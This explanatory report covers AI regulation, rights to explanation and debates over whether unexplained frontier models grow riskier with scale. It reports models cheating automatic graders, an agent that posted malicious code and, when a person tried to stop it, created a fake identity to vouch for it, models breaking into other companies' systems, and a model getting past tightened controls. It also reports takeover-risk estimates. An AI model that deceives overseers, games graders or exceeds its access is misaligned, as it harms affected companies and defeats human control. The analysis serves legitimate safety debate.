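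SB 53 does not require a model to pass any test, and no official has to approve a release. A developer could publish an alarming result, follow its own weak framework and still comply. The law does make misleading the public riskier, because a false statement can itself be a violation. The European Commission has more power, because it can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model and fine the developer for refusing. In both places, most of the evidence still comes from developers' own tests, with the difficulties that evaluation awareness and hidden abilities create. Unlike aircraft parts, frontier models have no accepted failure rate, and neither law requires a developer to explain how a model works before releasing it.

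### Explanations for the people affected

Some laws require explanations mainly to help people detect unfair treatment, rather than to prevent accidents. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives the example of someone who loses a job opportunity or a public benefit. If nobody can find out why the system made that decision, it may be hard to tell whether the person was treated unfairly, and a low overall error rate would not settle a complaint about one decision.

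The European Commission's *Article 86* says the AI Act gives people significantly affected by certain high-risk decisions the right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the organisation that used the system. The consumer group BEUC, which campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people cannot challenge an unfair, discriminatory or wrong decision if they do not know the reasons for it. Smart and colleagues made the same complaint on behalf of prisoners scored by COMPAS.

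European data protection law has a similar right for fully automated decisions, though lawyers long disagreed about its extent. According to AlgoSoc, an adviser to the EU court thought people should learn both the method and the reasons for a particular result. In February 2025 the court ruled in the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied in terms the customer could understand, and that a complicated formula would not meet this requirement. The court suggested that saying how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

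A company can find out what would have changed an opaque network's decision by running the network again with altered inputs, without tracing its computation. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant who earns €2,000 a month, and the reruns show that the network would have accepted the same person with an income of €2,300, or with one fewer late payment. The applicant can correct a payment that the bank recorded wrongly, or apply again after a pay rise.

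But the reruns do not show whether the network is right to weigh late payments so heavily. They could also hide discrimination if the bank mentions the late payment but not that a different postcode would also have changed the answer. A regulator who suspects this would need to compare results across many applicants. American lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, and they face the same temptation to pick the most acceptable reason from a long list.

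An explanation that is good enough for an appeal may be of little use to a safety engineer. The reverse is also true, since a complete map of the neurons in a credit-scoring network would not tell an applicant what to do next.

| Sector | Evidence required | Role of explanation | Duty after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine (US) | Safety and performance for a stated use and group of patients | Can exempt some advisory software from FDA review | Report serious harm; keep updates within the authorised plan |
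| Aviation (EU and US, partly proposals) | Control of data and training; tests across the stated operating conditions | Depends on whether an engineer, investigator or pilot needs it | Monitor in service; assess each new version |
| Banking (US, non-binding) | Sound design; predictions that match outcomes | One way to support conceptual soundness | Monitor, then adjust or rebuild if performance falls |
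| Road vehicles | US: the maker's own certification; EU and Britain: a case for safety relative to existing transport or careful drivers | Mainly for investigating crashes | Report incidents; fix or recall faulty vehicles |
| High-risk uses (EU, from December 2027) | "Appropriate" accuracy and robustness, with declared figures | Helps overseers know the limits and people contest decisions | Monitor performance; report serious incidents |
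| General-purpose models (EU and California) | Risk assessments and a framework for managing serious risks | No duty to explain how the model reaches its answers | Report serious incidents |

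## Arguments that the gap matters more as systems scale

Under European and Californian law, a developer can release a frontier model that nobody can explain. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think this will end in disaster. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that companies grow AI systems instead of designing them. Engineers know how training adjusts the weights, but they do not choose what the weights come to represent or what the finished system will pursue.

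The gap between how well AI systems work and how well theory explains them does not by itself show that larger systems are more dangerous. Farmers grew wheat for thousands of years without knowing any genetics, and they could trust a large field as much as a small one. Anyone who worries about scale needs to explain why the gap matters more as systems become larger, more general or more autonomous. The main arguments concern prediction, test coverage, checking, optimisation and the stakes of failure.

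### Abilities that appear without warning

According to the argument from prediction, any larger model may bring a dangerous ability that nobody has prepared for, because developers can forecast only its average loss, not its particular abilities. To prepare safeguards in time, they need to know those abilities before people use the model.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected evidence that abilities are hard to forecast. The paper defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training used about 2 × 10²² operations, and then the score jumped. On another test, which involves judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the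 training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with three times as many weights, later beat chance without the changes they had proposed.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that such jumps usually come from the way researchers keep score. If a model gives the correct token a probability p, its loss on that token is L = −ln p. If errors are independent, its chance of getting k tokens in a row right is

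pᵏ = e^(−kL)

The same formula applies to any task with k steps, all of which must be right. For a 20-step task:

| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 0.85 | 3 | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12.2% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 35.8% |

As systems scale, the number of wrong steps falls steadily, while the chance of getting every step right rises sharply. A small test exaggerates this jump. On a test of 50 many-step tasks, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will probably score zero.

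Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. When they counted wrong digits in GPT-3's sums instead of requiring a perfect answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. Their formula assumes that errors are independent, which they concede is not really true, but it still reproduces the shape of the published jumps. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that there is no evidence that in bigger models "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts".

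This explains many jumps, but they can still be harmful. An attack on a computer network may need 20 steps to work, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters to the victim. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) likewise argues that the choice of metric depends on what counts as mastering a task. Small errors in forecasting per-step accuracy also compound over many steps. If someone expects an accuracy of 0.90 per step and the true figure is 0.95, they will predict a 12% success rate over 20 steps when the actual rate is 36%.

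*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) points out that smooth metrics can mislead too. The Brier score, for example, adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. On questions with four options, a model that always puts 100% on option A averages 1.5 if the correct answers are evenly spread. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, half as much, though neither model has learned anything about the questions.

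Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that chance helps determine whether a network learns a skill. They trained hundreds of small networks to add, changing only the random seed among networks of the same size, and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes, the networks split into those that had learned the skill and those that had not, even under a smooth metric. The share that succeeded mostly rose gradually with size.

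Suppose 30% of training runs succeed at one size and 70% at the next. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 49% chance of seeing a sudden breakthrough and a 9% chance of seeing the larger model do worse. Developers of frontier models can rarely afford to repeat a run to find out whether they were lucky.

### How well can developers forecast scores?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) measured how often forecasts of task performance work. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, they re-examined 46 tasks and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). Other scores jumped, fluctuated or got worse as models improved. Two research teams also got trends of different shapes from the same questions when they set up their experiments differently.

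Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, had more success with a formula that skips the loss and predicts accuracy Q directly from training compute C:

−ln Q = A / Cᵅ

The researchers fitted the formula's parameters, A and α, separately for each of 12 benchmarks using smaller runs, then predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6, on school arithmetic. But they excluded runs that scored within five points of chance when fitting the formula. Their results therefore show that they can extrapolate an ability that has begun to appear, but not that they can forecast when a new one will.

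Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, look for earlier signs of problem-solving ability. They run a model over an expert's written solution and record how well it predicts each token, since a model that cannot yet solve a problem may still predict the crucial steps. They combined these measurements to rank 18 models, and the ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with performance on hard reasoning tests, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation for loss on ordinary web text was 0.36. The method also roughly halved the error of forecasts over an 18-fold increase in compute.

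*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to make the forecasts. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve. This improves prediction without improving explanation, because the forecaster is itself a trained network.

Forecasts of model capabilities are less reliable when training methods change. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the score that only 2% of models would exceed with a given amount of compute. Their estimates from older models held up well for newer ones on four of six benchmarks, but newer models kept exceeding the estimated score in mathematics. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that another forecasting method underestimated the mathematical ability of the reasoning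 models of early 2025.

Outsiders have little data for making better forecasts. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the public record, found figures for both resources and capabilities for only seven systems. Forecasters can instead extrapolate from trends over time. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates that the length of tasks the best models complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every six months. At that rate, it would grow from two hours to 32 hours in two years, but the trend does not show which 32-hour tasks models will be able to complete.

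Developers can often forecast scores on a known test when the training method stays the same and smaller models already do better than chance, so the claim that nobody can forecast abilities is too strong. The argument still applies to new training methods and to abilities nobody has thought to test.

### Situations that no test included

Tests are evidence about cases like those tested. As people give a system more tasks and let it work alone for longer, it more often encounters cases unlike any in the tests. If so, test results cover a shrinking part of what the system does, and knowing how it would behave in those untested cases becomes more valuable.

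Autonomy can greatly increase the chance that an agent meets a kind of situation that no test included. If one step in 1,000 leads to such a situation, a ten-step task has a 1% chance of including one, and a 1,000-step task has a 63% chance. An agent's earlier actions also shape what it meets later, so one odd choice can lead to a situation the testers never considered.

Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters in September 2026 that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not have represented the settings where the models were used. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Chan based this on recent incidents in which models broke into other companies' systems during testing. Some of those models were running internally without the safeguards on the public versions.

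But a system can handle unfamiliar situations well. If the agent fails in 1% of them, only about 1% of its 1,000-step tasks will go wrong for this reason. The argument must therefore also assume that systems do much worse in unfamiliar situations, and it is hard to measure performance in situations that nobody has thought of.

Developers can also reduce the number of situations that matter by limiting what a system can do. An agent with read-only access to email cannot send a harmful email, however strange its circumstances. Such limits require no theory of the network, but they make the agent less useful, and they fail if someone sets them up wrongly.

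### Answers that people cannot judge

People catch many of an AI system's mistakes by looking at its answers. If a system becomes much more capable than the people who check it, they will miss more of its mistakes, including when they rate its answers for training. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton compared the problem to asking a five-year-old to supervise a very tough adult (reported in Field (2026), *'Sock puppets'*).

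The comparison leaves out the many cases where checking is easier than doing. A small program can check a proof that no mathematician could have found. Patients cannot judge a surgeon's technique, but hospitals can count how many patients recover. The argument applies best to work that can't be checked quickly and whose results are slow to appear or hard to see, such as advice on economic policy or a plan for making the next AI system safe.

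Even people with the skill to check an AI system's work may not have time to check all of it. A programmer who reviews 300 lines an hour would need about 3,300 hours, or roughly two working years, to read a million lines of AI-written code. Companies can use other AI systems to review the code, but those systems may miss the same errors as the one that wrote it.

In an interview with Reed (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving says that AI companies' plans for aligning their systems might work, but that there is no compelling evidence they will still work when AI goes from human-level to superhuman. The evidence so far comes from systems whose work people can still mostly judge.

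### Training for the score

Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, and no score captures exactly what developers want. A more capable system can find more ways to score well without doing what they want. On this argument, good scores become weaker evidence of good behaviour as systems become more capable.

Training is more likely to teach a model to cheat when tasks are hard. Suppose a model gets past the automatic grader by cheating in 1% of its attempts at any task. On an easy task it also succeeds honestly half the time, so about 98% of the rewarded attempts are honest. On a hard task it succeeds honestly in only 0.5% of attempts, so two-thirds of the rewarded attempts are cheats. Training on the hard task then teaches the model to cheat, even though the grader is just as accurate at spotting cheats as it was on the easy one.

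Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training language models on people's ratings of their answers, made the argument at the Hinton Lectures. He and Hinton said the technique gives a system an incentive to get a high score rather than to help people. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that the UK AI Security Institute was testing. Field reports that the agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub and, when a person tried to stop it, created a second identity that posed as a user and vouched for the code.

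Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution. Sweet food contained energy, so natural selection favoured people who liked it, and their descendants invented sweeteners with almost no energy in them. They argue that training can likewise produce a system whose preferences make it behave well during training but differently when its options change. The analogy shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is. Unlike evolution, developers can examine a model, change its data and train it again.

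The tests by the UK institute and Gray Swan do not support a simple link between capability and cheating. A pessimist can answer that a more capable model may hide its cheating better or recognise the test. That is possible, but then falling rates of cheating cannot count against the pessimist's view, and other evidence is needed to settle the question.

Christiano expects that better graders and fixes for cheating will help for the next few generations of models. But he told the podcaster Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under control.

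### Failures that leave no second chance

Engineers made boilers and bridges safer by studying the ones that failed. This works only if people survive the failure and can still correct the cause, but an AI system with goals of its own might resist attempts to stop or change it. If some AI failures are irreversible in this way, developers have to prevent the first one and cannot learn how by trial and error. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot bring back for repairs.

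Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots", and that a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. In a lecture quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he puts the risk of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He puts the risk for the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Christiano, who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, was speaking as a private citizen.

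The estimates are compatible. A constant yearly risk of about 21% would give about a 50% chance of takeover over three years, and Christiano says the risk for the next year is well above 10% if developers take no precautions that slow them down. But the estimates are one expert's judgements, with no record of past takeovers to check them against.

A record without disasters is weak evidence of safety. If each new generation of models had a 2% chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one over ten generations would be about 18%. Ten generations without a disaster would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a risk of up to 26% per generation.

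People can learn from smaller failures. For example, OpenAI tightened its controls after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Whether such lessons help against a takeover depends on how closely the smaller failures resemble one. Yudkowsky and Soares think a system able to take over would behave differently from one that could not, so lessons from weaker systems might not carry over.

High stakes also do not show that a theory is the right remedy. A theory that predicts average behaviour would be little help against a single disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt to the race to build superintelligence. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect the algorithms from theft, which he thinks could take six to twelve months. He admits that few people agree.

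### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the main opposing case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to rearrange their buildings and their work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a new AI ability similarly has to become a product, and organisations then have to change how they work before they can rely on it. They expect this to take longest where mistakes could do serious harm. People would then have time to find failures while the harm is still limited.

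Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control a system without understanding it. Engineers already give software only the permissions it needs, monitor it, and add backups and ways to shut it down. They doubt that anyone would put an AI that took instructions too literally in charge of something important, because it would have failed at smaller jobs first.

Slow adoption is not guaranteed even where lives are at stake, as hospitals' wide use of Epic's flawed sepsis model showed. It also offers little protection against failures inside AI companies. The models that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 were still in testing, so the break-ins did not depend on customers adopting them. The argument about smaller jobs is also weaker for a system that behaves well until it has more power than for a clumsy one.

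### What gradual release can catch

Developers who release a system in stages can create some of the time that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Suppose a fault causes harm once in 10,000 sessions. If 1,000 people use the system 30 times each, the developer can expect three failures and has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Releasing it to a million people immediately would cause about 3,000 failures if each of them also used it 30 times.

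Releasing a system in stages can reveal common faults with little effort, even when nobody can explain how the system works. This depends on users noticing the failures and on early users resembling later ones. It is less useful for finding faults that appear only when many agents interact, such as agents copying one another's cheating, or for testing a system whose behaviour changes when it gets more access.

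### Larger models can be more regular

Some behaviour becomes easier to predict with scale. Zhao and colleagues replaced the last part of two language models with random weights, trained each one 80 times and tested them on multiple-choice questions. The smaller model, with half a billion weights, relearned how to answer in only some of the runs, while the larger one, with 1.5 billion, relearned it every time.

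*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in models with 14 million to 410 million weights, using ten training runs of each size. Some of the smaller models never learned to copy a repeated sequence, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models also learned earlier on average.

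All these models are tiny by current standards. A larger model may also be predictable on old skills but unpredictable on harder ones that it is only just able to learn, and safety teams most need forecasts for those harder skills.

Baherwani and colleagues also explain part of why abilities appear suddenly. A language model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens. Just as a model became able to do a task, some of its attention units, called heads, switched from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on the relevant tokens. The researchers then copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the ability appeared into the same model just before it. This gave the earlier model most of the ability, which is good evidence that learning which tokens to attend to had been the obstacle.

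People who say that theory will catch up hope for results like this. In 2022, Wei and colleagues could find few compelling explanations of emergence, and four years later researchers have a tested mechanism for several simple tasks. Lourie and colleagues note that neural networks were notoriously hard to train until researchers learned to do it routinely, and they think forecasting may improve in the same way. However, Baherwani and colleagues identified the important heads by comparing a model before and after the jump, so their method explains a jump that has already happened, and the systems that theory has to explain keep changing.

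### Where the two sides disagree

Optimists and pessimists mostly agree that nobody can fully explain these networks and that tests miss things. They disagree about how much time people will have to respond. Christiano sees perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year unless developers slow down, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect change over decades. Change over decades would let people deal with unpredicted abilities and untested situations as they arise, as they have with other technologies. If change comes as fast as Christiano fears, a model could become dangerous before regulators or customers have learned much from the one before it.

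The two sides also disagree about whether controls outside the network will keep working. Permissions, monitoring and shutdown switches make an explanation less necessary as long as the system cannot get around them. Events in 2026 partly support each side. OpenAI's tighter controls did not keep another of its models offline in September, but the company was able to pause the model's training and change the controls again, which is how ordinary safety engineering is supposed to work.

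The remaining dispute is whether smaller failures will give warning of serious ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on faults showing up in minor tasks first. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the decisive failure to come from a system that has had no reason to reveal the fault earlier. Researchers can test part of this now by giving models more access in controlled settings and checking whether their behaviour under tight limits predicted what they did with it. Such experiments cannot fully reproduce a situation in which a system could really take control.
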